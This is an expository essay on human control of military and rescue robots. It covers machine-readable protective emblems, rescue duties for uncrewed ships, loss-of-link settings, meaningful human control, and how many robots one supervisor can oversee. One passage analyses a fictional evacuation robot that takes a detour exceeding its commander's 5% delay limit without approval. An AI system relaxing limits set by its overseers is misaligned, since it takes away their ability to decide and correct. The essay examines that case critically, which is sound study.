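Defences that hurt nobody are easier to justify, and they don't require software to judge whether a person may be shot. The *San Remo Manual*, a 1994 expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, allows hospital ships to use "purely deflective" defences such as chaff and flares, which draw missiles away. Smoke, netting and drone jammers could protect a ground robot in a similar way, if the jammer did not also cut the operator's link to the robot.

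### An emblem that machines can read

A painted red cross works badly on a small robot. Mud or darkness can hide it, and a thermal camera may show the robot only as a warm rectangle. Software that guides a drone through the last seconds of its flight may not be designed to detect the cross.

The law already accepts signs that people can't see. Along with flashing blue lights, an annex to the Protocol provides for radio signals and radar transponders, mainly for medical aircraft. The Case Matrix Network, which helps lawyers prosecute international crimes, lists light, radio and electronic signals among the ways to prove that the target of an attack had shown its protected status.

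The ICRC has been working on a digital emblem for hospital computers and other medical systems that a cyberattack might hit. In one design, ADEM, an authority such as a government signs a digital certificate that others can check but can't forge. Checking it is meant to look like ordinary network traffic, so that attackers can do so without revealing themselves. Engineers could adapt this design to vehicles by having a robot transmit a signed message with its position and the time.

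Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, two Australian researchers, propose building weapons that recognise protected signs and people who are surrendering, and do not strike when they detect either. Protective signals and such weapons depend on each other, because a signal has no effect unless weapons are built to detect it.

A digital emblem would suit robots that change roles, because a commander could switch it on for the return trip and off afterwards, with a record of who gave the order. It would also have to resist copying. If a robot carrying shells could replay a medical robot's signal, the enemy would soon ignore the emblem on both. Including the robot's position and an expiry time in the signal would make replay harder, but an army could still issue a genuine certificate to the wrong robot. Rego makes a similar point about painted emblems, which don't limit what a drone can do.

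The larger problem is that a transmitter reveals the position of a machine that survives by hiding. That risk is worth taking if the enemy respects the emblem, but if Russian forces fire at anything that moves, a beacon only helps them aim. A digital emblem could prevent mistakes by an attacker who wants to obey the law, which may become more useful as drones choose more of their own targets, but it offers no protection against an attacker who ignores the law.

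### Sailors in the water

At sea, uncrewed vessels may take away a chance of rescue that sailors used to have. Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention requires the parties to a conflict to take "all possible measures" after each engagement to search for and collect the wounded, sick and shipwrecked. Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017) point out in *Naval robots and rescue* that if the only vessel nearby is a robot with no rescue equipment, there may be no possible measures to take. A navy could therefore escape the duty in practice by designing its ships without the means to rescue anyone.

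They argue that larger uncrewed warships should therefore have some ability to help the shipwrecked. Anyone at sea may end up in the water, so all sailors benefit from a practice that seldom burdens a ship much. It also gives hope to the shipwrecked and their families, and lets sailors treat a defeated enemy as a human being again.

Sparrow and colleagues accept that weapons that destroy themselves when they strike, such as torpedoes and mines, can't be expected to rescue anyone. This would exempt the explosive boats that Ukraine has driven into Russian warships, but not a vessel that fires its weapons and stays in the area. Rescue equipment may make such a vessel larger, slower or more expensive, and stopping may reveal where it is. Sparrow and colleagues answer that the laws of war often make winning harder, and that the usual excuse for leaving people behind, the danger to the crew, is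 much weaker when there is no crew.

They suggest three levels of help. Any suitable vessel or aircraft could report survivors' locations to whoever can collect them. Uncrewed boats, and perhaps submarines, could also release life rafts. The largest could eventually take survivors aboard, although someone would have to prevent them from seizing the ship, and the wounded would probably depend on one another for care.

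The first two levels look fairly practical now. The vessel that took the armed robot to Kinburn could presumably have carried a raft instead, and the Greek coast guard learned to use a remote-controlled lifeguard buoy in a few days in 2016. Reporting survivors is the easiest to justify as a minimum, since a warship that can find targets can often detect a life raft. A delay in reporting is easier to justify for a submarine that depends on staying hidden.

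Civilian shipping rules will not close this gap for navies. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has been developing a code for autonomous cargo ships. Under its 2025 timetable, a voluntary version was due in May 2026 and a binding one would take effect in January 2032. Drafts included a chapter on search and rescue, but the code does not cover warships.

The existing civilian duty also has a weakness. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea requires a ship's master to help people in distress if the ship is "in a position to be able to provide assistance". The owner of an uncrewed cargo ship with no raft to drop and no way to lift anyone aboard could argue that the only assistance it can provide is to pass on their location.

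## How can a commander keep control of a robot that is out of contact?

Once the link to a robot fails, its commander can't steer it, stop it or respond to its requests. The only remaining control comes from what people decided beforehand, such as the route, the limits, and what the software should do when it gets no response. Those decisions are fairly easy to make for a robot carrying water but much harder for one carrying a wounded person.

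### Why links fail at the worst moment

The conditions that endanger a robot often cut its communication link too. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) attributes poor connections to surroundings such as buildings and tunnels, and to deliberate enemy interference with the signal.

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency the robot's receiver uses. In open air, a signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the operator is 10 kilometres behind the robot and an equally powerful jammer is 2 kilometres ahead of it, the noise reaches the robot 25 times stronger than the commands. Jamming is therefore worst at the far end of the trip, where the robot picks up the casualty.

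Terrain has a similar effect. A ground robot's antenna is low, so a small rise can block the signal. Trees absorb radio waves, and the sides of a ravine block satellite signals. But trees and ravines also hide the robot from drones, so the safest route often has the worst connection.

Rubble blocks radio signals, so they are weakest deep inside, where a robot is most useful. At the World Trade Center in 2001, rescuers lost a robot that they had sent into the rubble with a radio link instead of a cable. Robots on cables can be lost too. In October 2011, a robot called Quince was surveying a damaged reactor building at Fukushima when its communication cable broke, and its operators had to abandon it there.

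A network failure can also cut contact, even without enemy action or obstructing terrain. On 24 July 2025, a worldwide failure of the Starlink satellite network disconnected Ukrainian units along the whole front for about two and a half hours.

### Stop, return, continue or hand over

Someone has to choose what the robot will do without a link before it sets out.

| Setting | What the robot does | Main danger with a casualty aboard |
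|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts and waits for the link to return | The patient lies in the open without treatment |
| Return | Drives back to its starting point or to the last place with a signal | The starting point may be the battle the patient has just left |
| Continue | Drives on to its destination by itself | Nobody can respond to a new hazard or to a change in the patient's condition |
| Hand over | Accepts commands from another operator, usually over a different link | The new operator may not know the route or the patient's condition |

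Stopping is the usual choice for machines that work near people, and it suits an empty robot in a village street, but it can be deadly when the robot is carrying a patient. Euromaidan Press describes Russian drones and artillery attacking evacuation robots, and a stationary robot is easier to hit. The patient may also have little time. *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a Ukrainian soldier who needed more than a litre of blood at his position before a ground robot could carry him 14 kilometres to safer ground. And if terrain has blocked the signal, a robot that stays still may never regain it.

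A robot set to return to its starting point when it loses contact will carry a casualty towards a hospital if it came from the rear, but back into the fighting if it belongs to the unit under fire. The crew should therefore check this setting when they load the casualty. Going back only as far as the last place with a signal is often a good compromise, although a drone may be watching the road the robot has just used.

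The return setting can fail. In August 2010 the US Navy lost its link to a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, during a test flight in Maryland. The aircraft should have flown back to its base, but because of a software fault it flew into restricted airspace near Washington. Operators regained control about half an hour later by handing it over to another ground station, which was possible only because that station was ready and within range.

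A robot that keeps moving after losing contact may meet something its software can't handle. *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026) describes how two local people on bicycles stopped and pulled a robot out of the mud with a rope. *Ukrainian civilian risks life to clear path for frontline ground robotic drone* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) describes a resident clearing an obstacle so that a National Guard robot could proceed. Even an operator with a perfect connection could not have moved that obstacle. An army shouldn't plan on such help, because it puts the helpers in danger.

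Aircraft have fewer options because they use up their batteries while they wait. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Tests First Aerial Drone Designed to Evacuate Wounded Soldiers* describes StarGate, a drone that can carry up to 150 kilograms for 15 kilometres and is meant to work despite jamming and without satellite navigation. To stop, such a drone has to land wherever it is, with the patient aboard.

Rescue robots usually carry no patient, which makes it easier to let them continue without contact. The US defence research agency DARPA tested this in its Subterranean Challenge, whose final took place in a former limestone mine in Kentucky in September 2021. Teams of robots, each supervised by one person, searched for objects such as backpacks and dummies representing survivors. A robot that took a wrong turn mostly wasted its team's time. The leading teams expected to lose contact, so their robots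 dropped radio relays along the way, kept exploring when the signal failed, and came back into range to report what they had found.

*Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 42 papers on robots that change their level of autonomy during a task. If a robot works more independently whenever its link weakens, it has the most autonomy when people are least able to supervise it. Taking control back is also difficult. The review cites the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who argues that operators of very reliable automation are less likely to know enough to take over. An operator who regains contact after ten minutes has to work out where the robot is, what it has done and how the patient is. The review found almost no research in which people described working with such robots.

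### Control without steering

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person can control a machine without constantly steering it, even from far away and through decisions made long before. Someone who merely presses a button when a light comes on, they argue, may have no real control. They adapt a theory of free will in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. For machines, these requirements become two necessary conditions for control, called tracking and tracing.

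Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. We can test this by asking what the system would do if the facts were different. For example, a supply robot that passes the test would detect a child in the road and brake, but would keep going if the road were empty.

A good record doesn't prove that a system is responding to the right things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs but was detecting snow in the background. A supply robot could have a similar fault if everyone on the test track wore a reflective vest. It might have learned to brake for vests rather than people, and would then hit a villager who wasn't wearing one.

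The relevant reasons need not all be the operator's. A commander may want shells delivered quickly, while the law requires constant care to spare civilians. A robot that responded only to the commander's wish for speed would still be under someone's control, because the account doesn't guarantee that the person in control wants the right thing.

Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this to drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for the crash because they chose to drink. Similarly, an officer who sends a robot into a radio dead zone can't stop it there, but could have chosen a different road or setting.

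Suppose engineers have set a supply robot to continue for 500 metres after it loses its link, and today's route takes it through a hamlet in that distance. The engineers know about the setting but assume that the army will choose suitable roads. The lieutenant who sends the robot accepts responsibility for it but believes that it stops as soon as the link is lost. Unless someone else both understands what the robot will do and accepts responsibility for it, the tracing condition fails. That failure doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame for an accident. An hour's training for the lieutenant could fix the problem. So could a route with no houses on the stretch without a signal, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow people to gain control by changing the surroundings as well as the machine.

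Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise as it happens. A commander has only prior control over a robot that is out of contact. Prior control gives people time to think, which they often lack once the problem arises, but they know less about the situation than they would then. The researchers recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments.

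They also asked eight soldiers to work with a simulated robot dog in virtual reality. The robot was unarmed, and the scenario was a search for victims after an explosion in a block of flats. Participants said they felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. But some also said they didn't want to approve its actions all the time. A simulation with eight people is weak evidence about a battlefield, but both complaints are plausible. Together they favour clear instructions beforehand and short reports afterwards.

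### Orders written in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" containing instructions for a robot that will be out of contact. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive listing the treatments they want if they become unable to decide. One of her less controversial examples is a set of rules for robots sent into tunnels to find and help trapped miners.

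The commander would first practise with the system in simulations, together with lawyers, engineers and people who know the operation. They could slow down a fast mission or speed up a slow one until a person could follow each decision. The directive would then describe the robot, the conditions it can work in and the missions it may carry out. It would also set out the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and what should happen if the robot is damaged. The robot would keep a record while out of contact and deliver it when contact returned.

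A directive might require an evacuation robot to continue along the approved route after two minutes without a signal, stay out of the village, and back up to the last place with a signal if something blocks the track. A lawyer could read these rules before the mission, and an investigator could compare them with the robot's record afterwards.

This fits the tracing condition well, because the person who signs has studied what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it. Devitt adds that a commander given misleading or partial information has not really made the decision, so a signature on a form that nobody had time to read would mean little.

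The main difficulty is foreseeing what will happen. Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that medical directives often don't affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that patients did not imagine. Battles are at least as unpredictable. She replies that people can limit a machine's actions more tightly than the course of an illness, and that the robot will keep to its instructions and take only permitted actions. That makes it predictable, but if nobody anticipated a fallen tree, a robot following its directive may stop in front of one and go no further.

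### Three routes and a fallen tree

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) would give the robot more freedom. Its model is based on mission command, which dates back to the Prussian army and is now NATO's general approach. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, the result they want and the risks they accept, and subordinates work out how to achieve that result. If the situation changes, they should use their initiative within the commander's intent. The paper proposes that robots work in the same way and illustrates this with a fictional evacuation.

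A soldier is wounded and unconscious, and needs surgery immediately. Enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander tells a ground robot, in ordinary speech, to take the soldier to a field hospital, and the robot proposes three routes:

| Route | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Across open ground | Fastest | Highest risk that the enemy detects the robot |
| Off-road, partly under trees | Moderate risk of detection | Debris may block the way |
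| Through steep, narrow terrain | Lowest risk of detection | Slow, and may drain the battery |

The commander chooses the route under the trees and tells the robot to prioritize concealment over speed. The robot must report back immediately if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits, and "notify me with a recommendation" if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the journey time. The robot repeats the main points of the order, as a soldier would, and leaves.

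The track is dustier than expected, so the robot slows down to avoid raising a visible cloud. This adds 2 to 3% to the journey, which is within the robot's limits, and the commander agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the way. The only detour that keeps the robot hidden adds 7% and increases the risk of a breakdown. The robot sends a message reporting this and that the patient is stable, but the message does not get through because the robot is in a dead zone. It sends another message to say that it is going ahead, and starts the detour.

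The commander receives the news while the robot is still on the detour, approves the route and tells the robot to continue, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

On a one-hour journey, 5% is three minutes and 7% is 4.2 minutes. Few people would want a robot to leave an unconscious soldier in the woods over a difference of 72 seconds. But the small numbers make the story easier to accept than the general rule behind it, which lets a robot relax a limit when it can't reach the person who set it.

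### Was the detour under the commander's control?

Hepworth and colleagues think the robot acted as a good subordinate would. The commander wanted to save the soldier's life, keep the robot hidden and avoid delay, and the detour served those aims better than waiting. The army had trained, tested and certified the robot for such missions, and the commander had accepted the risk of letting it act without detailed instructions. People could also check the record of its decisions. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a robot that needs a constant link gives the enemy an obvious way to defeat it, and that armies already assign responsibility through command. In their view, the commander remains accountable for the whole mission, including the parts the robot worked out for itself.

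Whether the robot broke its order is debatable. The commander asked for a notification and a recommendation, and did not explicitly tell the robot to wait for an answer. The robot tried twice to notify the commander. But a recommendation is pointless if the commander has no decision left to make, and Hepworth and colleagues describe the detour as originally unapproved. The order is also unclear about whether the delay from driving slowly counts towards the 5%. If it does, and the 7% is on top of that delay, the total is nearer 10%.

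The detour probably satisfies the tracking condition, because the robot responded to the commander's most important reason, saving the soldier. This seems to fit a rule by the philosophers Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, which Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. Under the rule, a system should follow an immediate reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one. In their example, a driver takes manual control of a self-driving car and fails to slow down for an obstruction, so the car takes control back because safety is the more distant reason. If the 5% limit is the immediate reason and saving the soldier is the distant one, the limit should give way.

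But the limit also had a more distant purpose: to let a person decide when the trade-off between the patient, the robot and the unit changed. The rule doesn't establish which purpose should take priority. Kozlovski argues that reasons often fail to identify a single best option because there is no common unit for weighing them. Here the detour kept the patient hidden but made a breakdown in the dead zone more likely. One sensible commander might have taken it, and another might have sent two soldiers with a saw. Kozlovski suggests that software could detect such cases and refer them to a person, but a robot in a dead zone can't contact anyone.

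One good outcome is also weak evidence of what the robot would have done in other circumstances. It might not have taken the same detour if the track had led past a school, or if the delay had been 40%. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond *demonstrably* to the relevant reasons, so somebody would have to test such cases.

Whether the tracing condition is met depends on what the commander knew. If the commander had learned in training that the robot relaxes some limits when it loses contact, and sent it out anyway, the detour traces back to that choice. If the second message came as a surprise, the detour doesn't trace back to the commander. It might trace back to an engineer who designed the setting, but only if the engineer also expected to answer for what happened to patients.

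The approval doesn't mean the commander had control when the robot left the track. It did give the commander real-time control over the rest of the detour, since the commander could have ordered the robot to turn round. It also put a person on record as accepting the decision, which helps with accountability. But people readily approve decisions that seem to be working. If the first news had been that the robot was lying on its side in a ditch with a dying man, the commander might well have said that it had no permission to be there.

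Repeated approvals could also weaken the limits. After the mission, the fictional robot reviews its performance to improve. If it treats the commander's reply as a sign that it acted correctly, it may learn that a 5% limit allows 7%. Human subordinates also learn which rules their superiors enforce, but a software update could spread the lesson to every robot in the army overnight.

The comparison with a human subordinate is limited, because a lieutenant who exceeds an order can explain why and can lose their job if the explanation is bad. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines, and they propose that commanders develop confidence in the robot's performance instead. They are more optimistic about the other principles. In 2020 the security scholar Robert Bunker judged that machines could only partly meet the requirements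 for understanding, intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four ratings to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They rely partly on large advances in AI since then, but also on their own story about an invented robot, which illustrates mission command but isn't evidence that a real robot could manage it.

The commander commanded the robot by giving it a purpose and limits. Whether the commander also controlled the detour depends on what the commander had decided, or at least knew, about what the robot would do if it lost contact, which the story leaves out. If the commander didn't know the robot was free to exceed the limit, then nobody controlled the robot's choice, even though it was a good one.

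### Limits that hold without a link

One more sentence in the order could have settled most of this. A commander who expects dead zones can say which limits the robot may relax, by how much, and which it must never relax:

| Limit | While in contact | Without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from all causes | Ask above 5% | Accept up to 15%, then take the fastest permitted route |
| Risk of a breakdown | Ask if it rises | Accept a moderate rise only if waiting would be worse for the patient |
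| Driving through an inhabited village | Only with approval | Never |
| Leaving the cleared lane through a minefield | Never | Never |

The figures are only examples, but under such an order the robot would already have had the commander's authority to take the 7% detour. The order combines Devitt's written permissions with the initiative that Hepworth and colleagues want. The robot would be allowed to choose a detour that nobody had listed, but not to endanger a villager to save a few minutes.

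Fixed limits can cause harm. If the only route to the hospital runs through a village the robot is barred from entering, its patient may die. Some commanders would prefer to let the software weigh the patient's life against the risk to the villagers. For now, a fixed limit seems better, at least where people outside the mission would bear the risk, because the commander can understand it before the robot leaves and testers can check whether the robot obeys it. If the limit proves too strict, a person can change it for the next mission and be held accountable for the change.

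The commander also needs to know where the link is likely to fail. In the story, the robot estimates journey time, detection, energy use and mechanical failure for each route, but Hepworth and colleagues don't mention radio coverage. The commander therefore chooses the trees without being told that this may remove the chance to decide later. A map of expected dead zones would show that trade-off. A previous robot's signal record would be a good starting point for the map, though it would be imperfect because jammers move.

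The order should also say how hard the robot must try to ask. An earlier message had got through, so there was probably a signal further back along the track. At 10 kilometres an hour, driving back 300 metres and returning to the tree would take about three and a half minutes, which alone would exceed the 5% limit on a one-hour journey. Asking might therefore have taken nearly as long as the detour. That delay may be worth it for a stable patient but probably isn't for one who is bleeding heavily, so a medic could set the maximum wait when loading the patient.

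In a collapsed building, a rescue team might set fixed limits that let a robot explore side passages for 20 minutes without contact but never push against debris. If the robot finds someone, it should normally come back into range and report. Being left may frighten a person who has just seen the first sign of help, so the team could have the robot play a recorded message and drop a relay with a microphone before it goes.

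## How many robots can one person oversee, and how well?

One person can direct a hundred robots in some conditions but needs help with a single robot in others. The number depends on how long each robot can work unattended and on the person's task. Armies want a high number so that they need fewer soldiers, while disaster teams often assign two or three people to one machine. A supervisor can have many robots on the screen without affecting what any of them does, so the number alone is a poor measure of how good the oversight is.

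### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced the measure in 2003. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to understand the robot's situation and give it new instructions.

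Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a supply robot can drive alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one operator can handle five such robots. The operator attends to each in turn, leaving the first at minute 3 and the fifth at minute 15. By then the first has driven alone for 12 minutes and needs attention again. The total is 12 divided by 3, plus one for the robot that the operator is attending to while the other four drive.

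If jamming cuts the neglect time to 3 minutes, the number of robots one person can oversee falls to two. An operator who still has five robots needs 15 minutes to attend to them all. In that time, each robot receives 3 minutes of attention, works alone for 3 minutes and waits for 9. On average, three of the five are waiting at any moment, possibly within sight of an enemy drone.

Even without jamming, five robots is the maximum, and a sensible target is lower. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) argues that estimates of an operator's capacity must include the time vehicles spend waiting for attention, because a long wait could make the whole system fail. The five-robot schedule leaves the operator no spare time, so if one robot gets stuck and takes 6 minutes instead of 3, the other four each wait 3 minutes. Problems also tend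 to occur together, since a jammer that affects one robot in a valley will probably affect the others there.

*Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) uses an equivalent formula to calculate the minimum number of robot arms needed to keep one person constantly busy. The arms learn from human demonstrations. They can safely wait their turn in a laboratory, but on a road under attack it is better for the operator to wait for the robots.

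Operators sometimes estimate that they can oversee only a few robots. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) adapted DARPA's underground search competition and had each operator direct three or four robots around a course full of obstacles. One operator thought four would be the limit for a half-hour mission.

### Why disaster teams count the other way

Robin Murphy, a roboticist who has worked at disasters with CRASAR since 2001, and Jennifer Burke proposed a different rule in a 2010 book chapter, *The Safe Human-Robot Ratio*. A team needs one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one more. A payload is equipment the vehicle carries for the mission, such as a camera. A drone with one camera therefore needs three people: one to fly it, one to study the pictures and one to look after everybody's safety.

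The table compares the two approaches for robots that each carry one camera. The fan-out columns use the times from the supply example and round up to whole people.

| Robots | People needed by fan-out, good link | People needed by fan-out, jamming | People needed by Murphy and Burke's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 21 |

The results differ so much because the approaches start from different problems. Fan-out starts with one person and adds robots until some have to wait, treating human attention as a resource to be used sparingly. Murphy and Burke start with a robot in an unfamiliar and dangerous place and add people until the team, the bystanders and the robot are reasonably safe. *Gnirut* (2018) reports their complaint that human-robot interaction research often ignored safety and assumed that fewer people per robot was desirable in itself.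 It adds that recommendations for safety-sensitive tasks typically call for two to five people per robot, though it predicts that better autonomy will soon reverse this.

Rescue robots are also often meant to let a person give their attention to someone or something at a distance, which is why disaster responders mostly prefer teleoperation. If a doctor is talking to a trapped person through the robot, its neglect time is zero, and the fan-out formula gives one robot per operator. The formula can never give less than one, so it can't show that a robot needs two people.

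Some robots work better with more than one person per robot. In *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, Murphy cites experiments in which two responders sharing a robot were nine times better at finding a victim than one responder alone. When CRASAR flew drones at the Kilauea volcano in Hawaii in 2018, two of its three squads had a pilot, a visual observer and a data manager, and the third had a pilot and an observer.

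Extra people don't prevent every mistake. At Kilauea, a tired crew flew one mapping mission three times because the drone had not recorded its pictures correctly. After Hurricane Michael later that year, two squads mapped overlapping areas with drones flying at the same time and altitude. One squad noticed the other's drone and moved its own out of the way. A person supervising both drones on one map might have spotted the overlap before take-off, so dividing the work among more people also has a disadvantage.

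In *Transitioning to Autonomy*, a 2015 NASA presentation, Murphy calls it a fallacy to compare the supervisor to an air traffic controller, as supporters of high fan-out often do. When an aircraft gets into trouble, the controller advises a pilot, who is already in the cockpit and has different skills. The lone supervisor of several drones has to take over flying the one in trouble, perhaps within 5 to 8 seconds, and neglect the others meanwhile. A drone travelling at 15 metres a second covers 75 to 120 metres in that time. Murphy adds that studies since the 1970s have found that people may not take over smoothly when automation fails.

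An army that sends cargo along a known road can plan with fan-out if it uses the neglect time it expects under jamming. A team searching a collapsed building should start from Murphy and Burke's rule. An evacuation robot may need both approaches on the same trip. It can share an operator with several other robots on the way out, but once a casualty is aboard, somebody should be watching them.

### One commander and a hundred robots

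If every robot works independently, an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots. Researchers who study swarms, large groups of robots that a person directs collectively, try to keep that effort roughly constant as the number of robots grows. Drew found in 2021 that they had succeeded mostly in simple simulations. By then, a US military programme, DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), was testing swarms of small drones and ground robots in mock towns on army bases.

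In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of one team's commanders during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The robots searched for printed tags that stood for civilians, enemies, explosives and intelligence. Some tags could disable a robot by Bluetooth.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed the town as a model on a table, with a symbol for each robot. The commander could select a building and order surveillance of it. Software then chose suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. The team also wrote a mission plan in advance, and the commander started it in stages.

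A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter, which often malfunctioned, recorded noise. Every five seconds, software trained in earlier experiments used these data to estimate mental, physical, listening and speaking workload. The researchers couldn't fit an eye tracker under the headset, so they took a visual workload value from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. They combined the five workload values into a score from 0 to 100 and counted 60 or more as overload.

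Over twelve shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable scores reached overload. That is 3.1%, or about half an hour in 17 hours. (Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal scores instead of the total.)

The overload was concentrated in a few difficult periods. On 16 November, visitors came to watch, and the commander tried to keep as many of the 91 real vehicles moving as possible. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of the scores reached overload. The longest unbroken overload came the next day, while the radio network was failing and the team was restarting its system with only 30 simulated vehicles. It lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

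This fits the reasoning behind fan-out, because a bad link shortens the time a robot can safely go unattended and lengthens the time a person needs to work out what it is doing. The other commander said "We were flying blind" when recalling sending out robots whose positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date. Both commanders also found it tiring to select individual robots when they couldn't trust the software to do so.

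Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title, which is fair if supervising means giving the swarm tasks and following its progress. But both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so their results may not apply to a newly trained soldier. The swarm also depended on other people, who changed batteries, watched for danger in the field and revived disabled drones. Murphy and Burke would count all of these people in the ratio of humans to robots. On the day the commander sent out 103 different vehicles, the swarm included 30 simulated ones.

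The results are even less informative about whether the commander would have noticed a robot about to hurt someone. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the network had little capacity. Indoors, the robots were out of contact. A commander with a hundred symbols and no video could not have seen a child step in front of a ground robot. Low workload is therefore weak evidence of good oversight, since a commander can keep it low by not looking at most of the robots. The same caution applies to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes another OFFSET system, designed for one operator to command more than 150 vehicles.

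### When the number changes during a mission

The number of robots a supervisor oversees often changes, because robots break down, lose contact or are handed over by a colleague who needs a rest. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people to watch seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones, each in one of four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

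Changing the number of drones by two between clips hardly affected accuracy, but the direction of the change affected how hard the task felt. Ten drones tended to feel harder after a clip of twelve than after another clip of ten, as if some of the earlier effort carried over. After a clip of eight, they felt no harder than usual and sometimes easier. With changes of eight or more, this effect on perceived workload faded, but people became less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease.

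Hunt and colleagues suggest adding robots gradually where possible. For example, an operator taking over a colleague's six vehicles could accept two at a time. But spotting a missing dot is much simpler than supervising a convoy. The researchers acknowledge that software could do most of this monitoring, and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

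They also consider it impractical to define one swarm size that people can manage, because fan-out varies so much with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour. The question is still open in civil aviation too. In April 2025 the American company Aptima (2025) announced a NASA contract to help develop a framework for deciding how many drones each person can safely control.

### Automation bias

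Even a supervisor with plenty of time may do no better than the machine alone. Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, can make people follow bad advice despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. In a rescue, an operator might hear faint tapping from a heap of rubble but move on because the software marked it as empty. Or the operator might stop watching the video because the software usually raises an alert when it detects a person.

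The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick observed both errors in a simulated flight task in 1999. Participants who had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than participants who had none. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and instruments they knew to be accurate.

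Pressure to supervise more robots can make this worse. By the formula, an operator who spends 3 minutes checking each route can handle five robots (12 ÷ 3 + 1), while one who glances at each route and approves it in 30 seconds can handle 25 (12 ÷ 0.5 + 1). The formula includes how long each interaction takes but not whether the operator checked the route, so a manager who looked only at fan-out would reward the second operator.

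People can also rely on software too little. Murphy notes that operators at Fukushima turned off their robots' autonomy. They may have been right to, but routinely rejecting good advice can do as much damage as accepting all advice.

### Measuring a supervisor's influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to what a joint system does. They call this causal responsibility. It is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's output is known:

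Responsibility = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the outcome, such as the route the robot takes, and Y is the machine's output, such as the route it recommends. H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's output is known. In the model, only the person can cause this uncertainty.

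Imagine software that recommends the left road half the time and the right road the other half. A supervisor makes the final choice and departs from the advice 5% of the time, whichever road it favours. The robot then also takes each road half the time, so H(Z) is one bit. Once the advice is known, there is a 95% chance that the robot follows it and a 5% chance that it doesn't:

H(Z|Y) = −0.95 × log₂(0.95) − 0.05 × log₂(0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 ≈ 0.29

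Dividing by one bit leaves a score of about 0.29. Other habits give these scores:

| How often the supervisor departs from the advice | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% of the time | 0.08 |
| 5% of the time | 0.29 |
| 20% of the time | 0.72 |
| 50% of the time, by ignoring it and tossing a coin | 1 |
| Always, by doing the opposite | 0 |

The last two rows show that the measure captures a person's independent influence, which is different from good judgement. The supervisor who tosses a coin gets the maximum score because knowing the advice doesn't help predict what the robot will do. The supervisor who always does the opposite of the advice gets zero because anyone who knows the advice can predict the outcome exactly.

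Two supervisors with the same score can have very different effects. Suppose that five of 100 recommended routes would take the robot through a crowded village for no good reason. One supervisor rejects exactly those five. Another picks five at random, and so rejects an average of 0.25 bad routes and 4.75 good ones. Both score about 0.29 if the advice is evenly split and each supervisor's rejections are too.

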